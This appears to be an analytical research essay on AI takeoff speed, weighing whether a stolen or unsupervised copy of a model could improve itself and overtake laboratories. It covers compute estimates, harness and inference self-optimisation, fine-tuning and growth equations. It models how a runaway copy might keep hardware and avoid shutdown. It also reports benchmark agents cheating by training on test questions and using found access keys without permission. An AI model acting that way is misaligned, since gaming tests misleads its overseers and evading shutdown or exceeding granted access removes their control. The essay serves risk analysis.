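Optimisation power is the effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is how hard the system is to improve. At first the effort comes mainly from people. The crossover is Bostrom's term for the point at which most of it comes from the system itself. After that, if recalcitrance stays constant and effort rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves by a steady percentage each year. If recalcitrance also rises in proportion to intelligence, the system improves by a fixed amount each year.

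Grace shows how far an ordinary company is from crossover. Suppose Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster to use, and its employees spend 0.5 per cent of their working hours searching. The company saves 0.05 per cent of its staff's time, so it makes its next improvement barely any sooner.

Bostrom thought recalcitrance, the difficulty of making a system smarter, might well be low for a machine of about human level. Its owners could buy more hardware, someone might find one last missing insight, and the machine could read the whole internet. A commenter on Grace's post found this argument weak, because developers would probably have used all the cheap hardware and text they could get in order to reach human level at all. Bostrom concluded that going from human-level AI to something radically smarter would probably take minutes to a few years, though he did not rule out decades.

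The speed matters because it affects whether the leading project gains what Bostrom called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for complete world domination. In the historical cases he looked at, leading projects were a few months to a few years ahead of the next, which is rarely decisive when progress is slow. A project six months ahead is 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, but 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Bostrom thought the winning project might be quite small if most of the necessary ideas were already public and a small team could put them together.

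### Christiano on gradual takeoff

In a reply for Grace's reading group, AI safety researcher Paul Christiano argued that new technologies normally spread because the group that has one usually sells or leases it, since it is worth more when more people use it. He also argued that a small group with a better method still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the method is good enough to make up for the group's small size. He estimated that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need to become something like 10,000 times as productive to outcompete everyone else, which he thought conceivable but unlikely.

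Another member of the group, diegocaleiro, objected that a project doesn't have to outproduce the world, since it might be enough to outmatch the armies of the northern hemisphere, and that it could also steal what others make. Christiano answered that a project that relies on theft has to be better at it than everyone else, and that other people are more likely to seize a rich AI company's assets than the company is to seize theirs. But he accepted that very fast gains would bring a decisive advantage, particularly if they took the world by surprise.

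Christiano, in *Arguments about fast takeoff*, later gave a test for a "slow" takeoff: world output doubles over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. Even a four-year doubling means growth of about 19 per cent a year, far faster than today, when output takes some 25 years to double. AI Impacts, a research group, applied a similar test to estimates of past world output and found two apparent cases where growth sped up too abruptly to count as slow, one between 4000 and 3000 BC.

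Christiano expects weaker AI to have transformed the world before very powerful AI arrives. The Astral Codex Ten post *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that his reasoning is partly common sense. Anyone who can build an impressive thing today could probably have built a slightly less impressive one a year ago, and that would have been useful too. His best point against the one-copy argument is that by the time a stolen or unsupervised model could do AI research alone, laboratories and governments would have been using models nearly as good for some time, on far more chips.

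Kokotajlo (2019) argues in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* that gradual progress might still produce a single winner. Ord notes that self-improvement would widen the gap between a leading system and a rival a few months behind. That would help the leader, who will not usually be someone who copied an older model.

### Three claims and six premises

These writers were sometimes arguing about different claims. The weakest is that a copy could improve itself somewhat, which Hanson can accept, since Engelbart's team also improved its own tools. A stronger claim is that the copy could keep improving, with another worthwhile improvement still possible after each round. The strongest is that it could overtake everyone else, including laboratories and states that started with far more resources. The second claim doesn't imply the third, because a copy could improve by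 10 per cent every year forever and still fall further behind a developer whose models doubled in capability each year.

Anyone who makes the boldest claim about a copy in the hands of a small holder needs something like these six premises.

1. The copy can do AI research without people. This is false if a person still has to take some necessary step, such as choosing which experiments are worth running or noticing that a result is wrong. Suppose people must do a tenth of the work. A laboratory could still become up to ten times as fast by handing over the rest, but a system running unsupervised would get stuck. All three claims need this premise if the copy is to work alone, though a copy that improves itself only somewhat needs to manage only a few kinds of research.

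2. Useful improvements are possible with its holder's compute. This is false if every change worth making takes a training run too big for the holder's chips. All three claims need it. One affordable improvement is enough for a copy to get somewhat better, but to keep improving it needs a supply that doesn't run out.

3. Each improvement speeds the next. This is false if improvements get harder to find faster than the system gets better at finding them, a balance that modern growth models try to estimate. A copy can improve itself somewhat without this premise. It can even keep improving, more slowly each time. But a holder who starts out behind needs it to overtake everyone else.

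4. Research can proceed without large experiments. A new training method might be cheap to use and still have taken hundreds of expensive runs to discover, so this premise can fail even if the holder could afford to apply every improvement. It is false if ideas that work on small models often fail on large ones and only a large test can tell which. Some improvement is possible regardless. With few chips, though, a copy needs this premise both to keep improving for long and to overtake anyone. A large laboratory can do without it.

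5. The holder can keep and enlarge its hardware. This is false if the money runs out, if the police seize the machines, or if a cloud company notices what is running and switches it off. For one improvement, the holder needs the hardware only until the work is done. To keep improving, the copy needs somewhere to run for months or years, and to overtake everyone it almost certainly needs more chips than it started with. A state that owns its data centres has much less to fear here than a criminal group, or a system that has no legal way to own anything.

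6. Better-equipped rivals do not make its gains irrelevant. This is false if the developer and others improve their own models faster, copy whatever the holder discovers, or use stronger systems to find and stop it. Only the claim about overtaking everyone needs this premise. A criminal group might do great harm with a model that gets steadily better at hacking, even if it never catches up with a single laboratory.

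If the six premises were independent and each had an 80 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all six hold would be about 26 per cent. The premises are related, though. A system good enough to do AI research alone would probably also be better at earning money for chips and at getting more out of small experiments. Some premises can also substitute for others. If the holder can get enough hardware, it can run the large experiments and doesn't have to rely on small ones. But the more chips the copy needs, the harder it is for its holder to get them without anyone noticing.

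## Which kinds of self-improvement a single copy could carry out

A model that works on itself can rewrite its harness, speed up the program that runs it, adjust its own weights, or train a new model from scratch. Rewriting a harness takes a few days of ordinary use of the model, while training a new large model takes thousands of chips for weeks or months. The first two premises of the one-copy argument are that the copy can do research without people and that useful improvements fit on its holder's hardware. Each could therefore be true for some kinds of improvement and false for others.

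### Rewriting the harness

The self-improvement that needs the fewest resources changes the model's harness and leaves its weights as they are. The model reads the harness code, writes an addition or fix, and runs the new version on test problems. It keeps the change if the score goes up. A person can set this up with paid access to a model, without having its weights.

The best-known experiment of this sort is in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025). A Gödel machine is a theoretical program that rewrites itself only after proving that the rewrite will help. Nobody can produce such proofs in practice, so the team tested each rewrite instead. They began with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in a deliberately minimal harness with two tools, one to run commands and one to view and edit files. In each of 80 rounds, the system picked an earlier version of itself from an archive, favouring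 versions with high scores and few descendants. That version analysed the logs of its own test runs, proposed a feature and added it to its own code. The team then tested the new version on ten coding tasks, and on another 50 if it could still edit code.

The best score on SWE-bench, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, rose from 20 to 50 per cent. On a second benchmark, which covers several programming languages, it rose from 14.2 to 30.7 per cent. The changes that helped were fairly mundane, such as replacing a single passage instead of overwriting a whole file, and making several attempts and having a model choose the best. When the team put Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had played no part in the search, in the finished harness, its score rose from 19 to 59.5 per cent.

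The team also ran a version in which the original agent made all the changes, however good its descendants became. Gains in that version tapered off quickly, which suggests that the improved agents were better at improving themselves, at least for 80 rounds.

The starting harness was so simple that much of the gain came from catching up with what people had already built. The final version roughly matched the best open-source harness that the benchmark's maintainers had checked, but fell short of the best closed ones. A harness helps a model use the abilities it has, and Zhang and colleagues accept that those abilities limit how far their method can go.

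Since 2025, researchers have loosened some of the restrictions on self-improving systems. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which judges a version by how well its descendants do, and Live-SWE-Agent, which rewrites its tools during a task. The Darwin Gödel Machine could not change its rules for choosing which versions to build on. But according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), newer systems called Hyperagents can edit the procedure they use to modify themselves.

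One run of the 2025 experiment took about two weeks. Testing 80 versions on 60 tasks each takes at most 4,800 attempts, excluding some extra tests of the best versions. If Kimi K3 did the same work and used half a million tokens per attempt, mostly for reading, the total would be 2.4 billion tokens. At two operations per active weight per token, that is about 5 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

### Making inference cheaper

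Faster inference lets the holder run more instances on the same chips, or run each one faster, but it doesn't make them more capable. To speed up inference, the model measures which operations take the most time, writes alternative code for them, checks that the results still match, and times the new code on the real chips. A computer can do all the checking, which makes this work unusually easy to automate.

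Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve, announced in May 2025, is the standard example. According to *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025), it keeps a population of programs. A language model alters some of the better ones, an evaluator that the user usually supplies scores the results, and the process repeats. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists data-centre scheduling and circuit design among its uses. In the case closest to self-improvement, AlphaEvolve worked on matrix multiplication code used to train Gemini, the family of models that AlphaEvolve ran on. Google DeepMind reported that this code became 23 per cent faster and that Gemini's training time fell by about 1 per cent.

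Making the code 23 per cent faster cut total training time by only 1 per cent because the code accounted for a small part of that time. A 23 per cent speedup reduces the code's own running time by about 19 per cent, so an overall saving of 1 per cent implies that the code took up about a twentieth of the training time. Reducing its running time to zero would therefore have saved only around 5 per cent.

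Small holders can use the same method. *CodeEvolve* (2025) describes an open-source counterpart that works with open-weight models and matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine benchmarks. The gains can be much larger than 1 per cent when the software is new. In 2026 NVIDIA's engineers and their AI agents more than doubled the speed of K3 on the same number of chips, presumably because the launch version had been optimised less than Google's training code.

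AI agents still fail at a lot of this work. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that OpenAI's agents failed 75 per cent of complex inference coding tasks in October 2026. These failures matter less when a computer can check whether an attempt succeeded. If one attempt in four succeeds and the attempts are independent, ten attempts have a 94 per cent chance of producing at least one success. Attempts by the same model are not independent, so the real chance is lower.

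Hardware limits how fast a copy can generate text. A B200 chip can read roughly 8 terabytes a second from its memory, so sixteen of them can read 128. The chips must read K3's active weights, about 52 gigabytes, for every token, which limits a single stream of text to about 2,500 tokens a second without speculative decoding. Running many instances at once can raise total output much further, until the chips run out of memory or arithmetic capacity. Storing each weight in fewer bits would also help, but K3 already uses only four.

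### Fine-tuning the weights

Fine-tuning can make each instance more capable. The model picks a skill and gathers examples of it, or tasks with answers that a computer can check. It attempts the tasks, adjusts its weights to make successful answers more likely, and tests whether the skill improved and whether anything else got worse. Moonshot improved K3's hacking skills this way when it made K3.1 Pro, though it had a company's hardware and staff.

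Memory is the first obstacle for a holder with little hardware. Ordinary training takes about 16 bytes per weight, because the chips store each weight at higher precision, along with its latest adjustment and some running averages. That comes to 45 terabytes for K3, while the smallest machine that can run K3 has about 2.3 terabytes. A common workaround is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small set of added numbers. LoRA usually works well for sharpening a particular skill, but less well for teaching a model a lot that is new.

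*PostTrainBench* (2026) measures how well AI agents can post-train small models on their own. Each agent receives a model that has had no post-training, a benchmark to improve its score on, and ten hours with one H100 chip. In March 2026 the best agent averaged 23.2 per cent, compared with 51.1 per cent for the developers' own post-trained versions of those models.

By November the gap had narrowed, at least on one of the small models, Qwen3-4B. The table gives some of the scores from *TrainExplorer* (2026), in per cent. Kimi K3 is the most relevant agent here because anyone can download it.

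| Test | Before post-training | Trained by GPT-5.6 Sol | Trained by Kimi K3 | Developer's own version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 0 | 93.5 | 0 | 84.0 |
| School mathematics | 21.1 | 75.0 | 76.4 | 82.2 |
| Medical conversations | 0 | 27.5 | 34.9 | 29.6 |
| Open-ended chat | 0.4 | 13.6 | 28.5 | 49.2 |
| Weighted average of all seven tests | 4.5 | 36.5 | 30.3 | 44.8 |

GPT-5.6 Sol closed nearly four-fifths of the gap between the raw model and the developer's version. The agents did well on tasks where a program can check the answer, but badly on open-ended chat. They also had an easier job than the developer because they could optimize for one test at a time, while the developer had to produce a single model that was good at many tasks.

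*PostTrainBench* reports that some agents cheated by training on the test questions, downloading a finished model instead of training one, or using access keys they had found to generate data without permission. The benchmark's makers could spot this and discount it. A copy working unsupervised might cheat on its own tests in the same way, then base its next round of self-improvement on a gain that isn't real.

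Anthropic (2026) tested how well AI can do both the research behind fine-tuning and the training itself. In August 2026 it had Claude look for ways to reduce ten measurable failures, such as deception, in small open models. Claude proposed a method, trained a model with it, read the scores and tried again. It found fixes for all ten without harming the models' general abilities. Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85 per cent of the gap in safety scores on deception, compared with 20 per cent for human researchers. The fixes also worked on a benchmark that Claude hadn't seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

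The 28 experienced researchers in that comparison had up to eight hours each, which is not long for a research problem. Claude did no better when it started from the humans' ideas, which matters more for the first premise. Anthropic concludes that such systems may not need guidance from experienced researchers, but limits this to well-characterised failures, meaning those that somebody has already defined and built a test for.

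This research can be cheap enough for a small criminal group to afford. In an earlier experiment, nine instances of Claude looked for ways to train a model on imperfect labels so that it would do as well as one trained on correct labels. They closed 97 per cent of the gap in a combined 800 hours. Anthropic put the cost at about $18,000, including the training runs, or $22 for each hour an instance worked.

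In all these experiments, a large model trained a much smaller one, so no model improved itself. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that comes closer to self-improvement. It generates post-training tasks, records agents working on them, and uses the records to train a model to be better at post-training.

Ten hours on an H100 is about 10¹⁹ FLOP. Fine-tuning K3 itself would take far more. If K3 made 100,000 attempts at practice tasks and wrote 50,000 tokens in each, generating the text would take about 10²¹ FLOP, and training on all of it would take up to another 3 × 10²¹. Gains level off when the model runs out of tasks that are hard enough to learn from but still possible to check.

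### Training a successor from scratch

Someone who wants a larger model or a different design has to train a new model. They collect and filter trillions of tokens of text and compare designs in small trial runs. They then train the chosen design for weeks or months, watching for faults that could ruin the run, and post-train the resulting model. A thief with only the weights would have to recreate the training code and data, perhaps with the model's help.

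If Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens, a figure chosen only for illustration, the 6ND rule gives about 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP, close to Epoch's estimate for GPT-4. That is nearly 40,000 times the compute of the harness search above. This estimate excludes the trial runs, and how large those need to be is a separate question.

No laboratory has reported an AI system that trained a competitive successor without people. Public experiments are much smaller. For example, Andrej Karpathy's autoresearch lets agents run experiments on a chip to lower a model's test loss, its error in predicting text it hasn't seen. Inside the companies, AI has begun to contribute ideas as well as code. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's researchers, people came up with the sampled ideas behind GPT-6 Astra, but the company's coding agent, Codex,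 helped generate key insights for the initial training of GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

Training a new model has no fixed limit on how much it can improve performance, unlike refining a harness or getting more out of the same chips. Most holders of the weights are limited by the cost of a first attempt at training one.

### How much research AI does unaided

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, gives the most detailed figures from inside a laboratory. In October, its agents completed an estimated 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, without human intervention, up from 23 per cent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13 to 35 per cent. Success rates varied a lot by type of work. The agents succeeded at 79 per cent of checks on training runs and far less often at inference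 coding.

People chose those tasks and decided how to describe them. The Rundown AI notes that the mix of tasks also changed over the period, so the results may partly reflect OpenAI's staff getting better at choosing what to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' research judgment.

Other laboratories use different measures. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* estimates the share of the company's AI research and development that Claude leads, meaning that it completes most of a task from a broad prompt under human supervision. That share rose from under 1 per cent in February to 26 per cent in August, though the estimate relies partly on Claude's own ratings. Google DeepMind counted code changes. Decrypt reported in *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026) that AI wrote most of the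 company's production code by October, but that a person still had to steer or contribute to about 88 per cent of changes, leaving about 12 per cent that AI handled alone.

A copy working without people would have to complete many such tasks in sequence. At a 46 per cent success rate per task, it would get through a five-step project without a failure about 2 per cent of the time. It can retry a step if it notices the failure, so the outcome depends on whether it can tell a good result from a bad one. It can do this for faster inference code by checking that the code gives matching results in less time. There is no such test for whether a research direction is promising. The first premise therefore looks close to true for harness changes, inference code and narrow fine-tuning, but is still unproven for the choices that go into a new model.

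The figures also come from people with a lot of hardware. OpenAI valued the median researcher's use of agents at $2,400 a day at list prices, and Udinmwen reports that some used up to $23,000. The machine Hyperstack rented for K3 cost about $1,540 a day. List prices include a profit margin and the models differ, but the thief with one server probably has less AI labour than a single OpenAI researcher, who can also run experiments on the company's chips.

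Those experiments may account for a good part of the progress. METR, an independent evaluator with unusual access to Anthropic, judged in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that AI assistance probably explained most of a recent speed-up at the company, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that Anthropic had a strong incentive to expand its research compute as AI made its staff more productive, and that counting this expansion cuts AI's share of the speed-up to less than half. If so, someone who stole a copy of Claude would get less than half of what made Anthropic faster.

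### The objection that self-improvement is lossy

In *Lossy self-improvement*, an Interconnects essay from earlier in 2026, Nathan Lambert accepts that models now help build their successors but expects the process to lose too much along the way to take off. The essay predicts that progress will look more linear than exponential in hindsight.

The first loss comes from narrow targets. Agents are good at raising a single score, while the best researchers make many ideas work together. A model that scores higher is not always more useful to people. Lambert thinks that over 90 per cent of the difficulty in post-training lies in the last 1 to 3 per cent of performance, especially if the model mustn't get worse at other things. He expects agents to improve quickly on PostTrainBench without this meaning much, and the scores since March fit that expectation. He also recalls that AutoML, software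 that automatically searched for better model designs, caused excitement during his doctorate but never changed how he worked.

Each added agent also brings a smaller gain, partly because instances of one model produce similar ideas. A person who can direct four agents well may not know how to use 400. Finally, Lambert points to company politics. People decide which projects get the chips, and no company is likely to give an AI system free use of billions of dollars' worth of compute.

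These losses affect holders differently. A criminal group with one server has no research committee and only about thirty instances to coordinate, and the same is true of a system running on its own. Narrow targets would hurt both of them more than they would hurt a large company, which has experienced people to notice when a rising score doesn't mean a better model.

Agents keep taking on work that seemed to need people. In seven months, OpenAI's agents doubled their success rate on shorter tasks and nearly tripled it on longer ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a benchmark on which AI systems reproduced published research results about 20 per cent of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, find that such abilities are also getting harder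 to measure. If Codex supplied key insights for GPT-6.2 Astra, AI is no longer confined to local tuning. One OpenAI researcher expressed "no confidence" that people would keep their edge in ideas.

The trend is evidence against any claim that AI will stay confined to small tasks. It is weaker evidence about judgment, because almost all the measurements use tasks that a person has already defined. Lambert could accept all these figures, since he expected agents to become central to AI development. He disagrees with the optimists about whether the gains compound, which can't be determined from these success rates.

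### One copy on one rented server for a year

Someone who has Kimi K3 could rent a single machine with eight B300 chips from Hyperstack for $64 an hour, or about $560,000 a year. It has half as many chips as the two machines Lambda tested, but they are newer and faster, so the estimates below assume the same total speed, with 32 instances together reading about 1,200 tokens a second and writing 300. For training, the estimates assume that the chips reach 40 per cent of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic. The workloads are rough guesses, and a real project could need several times more or less.

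| Improvement | Assumed workload | Compute (FLOP) | Time on the server |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the harness | 4,800 attempts at coding tasks | 5 × 10²⁰ | 19 days |
| Making inference cheaper | 10,000 candidate programs, timed for two minutes each | 10²⁰ | 18 days |
| Fine-tuning K3 on checkable tasks | 100,000 attempts with 50,000 written tokens each | 4 × 10²¹ | 200 days |
| Training a successor of K3's size | 30 trillion tokens | 1.9 × 10²⁵ | 82 years |

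The copy could complete the harness search several times. It would probably gain less than the Darwin Gödel Machine did, because it would start from one of the good K3 harnesses that are already free to download.

It could also finish a search for faster inference code. Timing the candidates takes most of the 18 days, since nothing else can run on the chips during each measurement. Here too, public projects have already done much of the work, so the holder would benefit from installing the latest version of vLLM first. Any further speed-up the copy finds would shorten its other projects. Fine-tuning, for instance, takes 200 days, nearly all of it for generating text, so doubling the generation speed would cut that to about 100 days.

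The copy could do only limited fine-tuning, because the server can't hold what it needs to train all of K3's weights. It would have to use LoRA or a similar method, and even that would barely fit. In a year it could complete one decent round of training, or perhaps two or three with faster code, on skills such as programming or hacking, where a computer can check the answers. If the copy had trained on the questions used to test it, a criminal group with one competent engineer could notice this from the results, but a system running alone would have to catch the mistake itself. The holder might also have been better off waiting for a newer model, because Moonshot published the weights of K3.1 Pro less than four months after those of K3.

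Training a successor is out of reach. In a year, the server could do about 2.3 × 10²³ FLOP of training, roughly one-eightieth of the amount required to train a model of K3's size on these assumptions. Using 8-bit arithmetic might double the server's output. Better methods would also help, but DeepSeek matched GPT-4 with a sixth of the compute only after 21 months of worldwide progress. At that rate, an eighty-fold improvement would take about four years. The copy could train something like AliceAI's model, which has 3 billion active weights, in about 17 months, or perhaps nine with 8-bit arithmetic. That model would be far weaker than K3, and the copy couldn't do other work while the chips were training it.

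The run that takes one server 82 years would take about five months on 1,600 such chips. A state or a large company with 100,000 of them could finish it in less than a week.

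## Whether improvement would speed up with compute held fixed

A single rented server could finish a few improvements to Kimi K3 in a year. Its progress in later years would depend on whether each improvement speeds up the next, which is the third premise of the one-copy argument. This premise is true only if the copy gets better at research faster than improvements get harder to find.

Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, in Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), illustrate this with an imaginary AI researcher that writes one paper a month. After two months and two papers, the software is efficient enough to run two such researchers on the same hardware. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that eighteen, they take three months and four and a half months. Progress keeps slowing because the number of researchers doubles each time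 while the number of papers needed triples.

If each doubling takes only one and a half times as many papers as the last, the second takes three papers, which two researchers can write in six weeks. Each later doubling then takes three-quarters as long as the one before, so infinitely many doublings would fit into eight months. Growth stays steady only if the number of papers needed exactly doubles each time.

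### The growth equation

Economists describe the same balance with an equation that Charles Jones introduced in 1995 as part of a theory of economic growth. In Ord's notation it reads:

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, dA/dt is how fast it rises, L is the amount of research labour, and δ is the productivity of each researcher. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, allows for duplicated effort. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is 0.5, they make progress only 1.4 times as fast, because they repeat one another's work or spend time coordinating. The exponent β, which is above zero, allows for ideas getting harder to find.

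Dividing both sides by A gives the growth rate, which is the speed of improvement as a proportion of the current level:

(dA/dt) ÷ A = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of human researchers, this rate falls as A rises. If β is 0.5, for example, the rate halves every time efficiency quadruples. Jones suggested that technology has still kept improving exponentially because it has allowed the population to grow, so there are more people to have ideas.

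AI labour can grow without any new people. If AI does all the research, L equals compute, C, multiplied by efficiency, since more efficient software runs more instances on each chip. Replacing L with CA gives:

dA/dt = δ C^λ A^(1+λ−β)

The growth rate is now δ C^λ A^(λ−β). If β is larger than λ, the growth rate falls toward zero as efficiency rises. If the two are equal, efficiency grows by the same percentage every year. If λ is larger, the growth rate keeps rising and efficiency would become infinite at a finite date, though the equation would stop describing real progress before then.

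### What past progress suggests

No one has yet observed AI doing all of its own research, so Eth and Davidson estimated the returns from the record of human researchers. Their measure, r, is the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research to date doubles. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives a simple version, in which r is 2 if doubling the researchers quadruples efficiency. In the growth equation, r is λ divided by β, so progress accelerates if r is above 1.

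| Field | Estimate of r |
|---|---|
| Computer vision | 1.4 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Reinforcement learning (how much training data it needs) | 1.6 |
| Programs that solve logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

Epoch produced all but the last of these figures. Its range for computer vision is 0.8 to 2.4, which Eth and Davidson consider more relevant to leading AI systems than the other four figures. They calculated the last figure, a rough estimate of 4, by dividing the typical algorithm's yearly efficiency gain (28 per cent) by the yearly growth in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates (about 7 per cent).

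Eth and Davidson raised their estimate of r for AI software to between 1 and 4, because these figures leave out several sources of progress. Better harnesses and fine-tuning multiply the gains from better training, and many advances make a model more capable without reducing the compute needed to run it. They then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2, because all this progress happened while researchers' compute was growing, and some of it may have depended on that growth.

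Each doubling takes twice as long as the one before at the bottom of that range, and about 70 per cent as long at the top. Eth and Davidson conclude that an explosion on fixed hardware is fairly likely if nobody prevents it, but that no one can be confident either way. It's hard to conclude more than that from a range with 1 in the middle, especially as the adjustments in both directions are largely guesses. In addition, the computer vision figure measures the efficiency of training models, but the number of AI workers depends on the efficiency of running them.

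Improvement could be fast at first even if it were slowing down. If r were 0.7 and the first doubling took a month, the next four would take 41, 55, 74 and 100 days, and software would improve about thirtyfold in less than a year. If r were 3, the next four doublings would take 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

### The same equation on a small holder's hardware

Eth and Davidson were thinking of AI developers with enough compute to run millions of instances. Applying the growth equation to a holder with much less compute gives a theoretical result that nobody has tested.

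Compute appears in the equation only as C^λ, which multiplies the speed of improvement. The exponent of A, which determines whether growth accelerates, doesn't contain C at all. In this model, then, a thief with one server and a laboratory with a huge data centre will either both accelerate or both fizzle out. They will do so at very different speeds. If λ is larger than β, solving the equation gives the time from the start to the asymptote, where A₀ is the efficiency at the start:

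t* = A₀^(β−λ) ÷ [(λ−β) δ C^λ]

In this formula, two holders who start with the same software differ only in C, so the time is proportional to C^(−λ). The table shows the time a holder with less compute would take, as a multiple of the laboratory's time.

| Holder's compute compared with the laboratory's | Time if λ = 0.5 | Time if λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 3.2 times as long | 10 times |
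| One-hundredth | 10 times | 100 times |
| One ten-thousandth | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The last row compares a thief who has an eight-chip server with a laboratory that has 80,000 similar chips. Suppose λ is 0.5 and β is 0.25, which makes r equal to 2, the top of Eth and Davidson's range for fixed hardware. If the laboratory's first doubling of efficiency takes six months, it reaches the asymptote after about three years. The thief's first doubling takes 50 years, and the asymptote is more than 300 years away. The thief reaches the laboratory's initial growth rate only after becoming 100 million times as efficient, about three years before the asymptote.

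The calculation assumes that both holders start with equally efficient software and let AI do all the research. It also assumes that λ, β and δ are the same for a small workforce as for a large one, that nobody buys more chips, and that the supply of improvements never runs out. It leaves out the compute used for experiments and treats improvement as smooth, though a server can run only a whole number of instances.

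The 50 years shouldn't be taken literally. New software often has large gains left that are easy to make. Engineers more than doubled K3's speed in three months, for example, and AI running on one server might find some gains of this kind in weeks. The equation counts these quick fixes and the discovery of entirely new training methods as a single quantity, so it is more useful for comparing holders over the long run, once the quick fixes are gone.

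The assumption that the holder gets no ideas from outside is also unrealistic, but dropping it weakens the one-copy argument. A thief can read published research and install free software. If public methods improve several times faster than the thief's own, most of the thief's progress will come from other people, as Hanson argued it would for any small project. A state with a tenth of the laboratory's compute is in a much better position than the thief, because it takes only three to ten times as long as the laboratory. New chips or stolen methods might make up the difference.

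How far a small holder falls behind depends on λ, which is hard to estimate. Knowing r doesn't help, since r gives only the ratio of λ to β. An r of 2 could mean that λ is 0.5 and β 0.25, or that λ is 1 and β 0.5. The one-server thief takes 100 times as long as the laboratory in the first case and 10,000 times as long in the second. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) builds a more detailed model of the same process. One reader complained of finding no justification for the paper's estimate of diminishing returns to parallel labour, and noted that half the inputs to another of its estimates came from asking five laboratory employees to guess.

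Small holders may face a further disadvantage, because some algorithmic improvements pay off only in large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues estimated that pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, became 2.5 times as efficient each year at the largest scale but only 1.5 times at small scale. Cunningham and colleagues show what this could mean with an extreme case:

capability = (the smaller of A and T) × T

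T is training compute. If T stays at 100 units and A rises from 10 to 100, capability increases tenfold. If A then rises from 100 to a million, capability doesn't change, because the holder has too little compute to use the better algorithms.

But Cunningham and colleagues also point out that researchers may have found algorithms for large scales because those were the ones they looked for. Developers with fast-growing data centres have had little reason to search for methods that suit a fixed amount of compute, while an AI system limited to a few chips would have a strong reason to. University laboratories already search for such methods to some extent. We therefore can't tell from the big companies' record how much such a search would find.

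### Why rounds matter

Improvement comes in rounds. A copy has to write and test better inference code before it runs faster, and a developer may train a new model for months before it can do any research. The growth equation leaves out these delays because it treats improvement as continuous, with every tiny gain immediately speeding up the search for the next.

Ord argues that this makes a vertical asymptote much harder to reach. If every round takes the same time, only a finite number of rounds can happen before any given date. Each round adds a finite amount, however large, so capability stays finite. The same is true if rounds get shorter but never fall below some minimum, such as one day.

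According to Ord's theorem, improvement can reach an asymptote only if the generation times of infinitely many rounds add up to a finite total and capability grows beyond every limit as the rounds go on.

One of Ord's examples does not satisfy the theorem. The first round takes one year, the second half a year, the third a third of a year and so on, and each round multiplies capability A by 2^A. Starting from 1, capability goes to 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth round, about two years and one month from the start, it is a number with 620 digits. But the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 and so on has no finite total, so there is no asymptote, and capability remains finite at every date, however large it becomes.

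Another example also passes, though its process is much less impressive. Round n takes 1/n^1.01 years, slightly less than in the first case, and adds just 1/n to capability. The gains shrink every round, but their total has no limit. The rounds take about 100.6 years in total, and capability goes to infinity at that point. After the first 100 rounds, which take about five years, capability has risen by only about five.

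A steadily rising growth rate needn't lead to an asymptote. Capability that grew by 10 per cent one month, 20 per cent the next, 30 per cent the month after, and so on, would never reach one. But it would make a huge gain within two years, and someone worried about a stolen or runaway model should worry more about that than about an asymptote a century away.

Generation time is the more practical quantity. Ord's estimates of it range from seconds for a better harness to months for better pretraining and decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines. The fast loops probably run out of useful changes soon if the rest of the system stays the same.

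On a single server, even one round of fine-tuning K3 takes more than half a year, and training a successor takes decades. Someone with the weights but little hardware is therefore limited to the self-improvement loops whose gains run out soonest.

Eth and Davidson concluded that long training runs would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent one. They suggest that a developer could use part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, for example, the developer could make the next run a third as long and still have a tenfold gain left for a larger model. Ord accepts that generation times could fall a long way like this, but disagrees with Eth and Davidson about how soon those times would reach a minimum.

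If they do, Ord thinks a plausible explosion would have several phases. Progress starts at the pace of human research. It then speeds up as AI takes over and rounds get shorter. Once the rounds can't get any shorter, growth settles into a fast but steady exponential. Finally, the room for improvement runs out and capability levels off. Measurements taken during the second phase might look like the start of an endless acceleration, and Ord warns that no measurement over a limited period can prove or rule out an asymptote.

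Ord also points out that the absence of an asymptote wouldn't make self-improvement safe. If AI made research ten times as fast and the speed-up never grew, the world would still get a decade of progress every year.

### Whether the loop is strong enough yet

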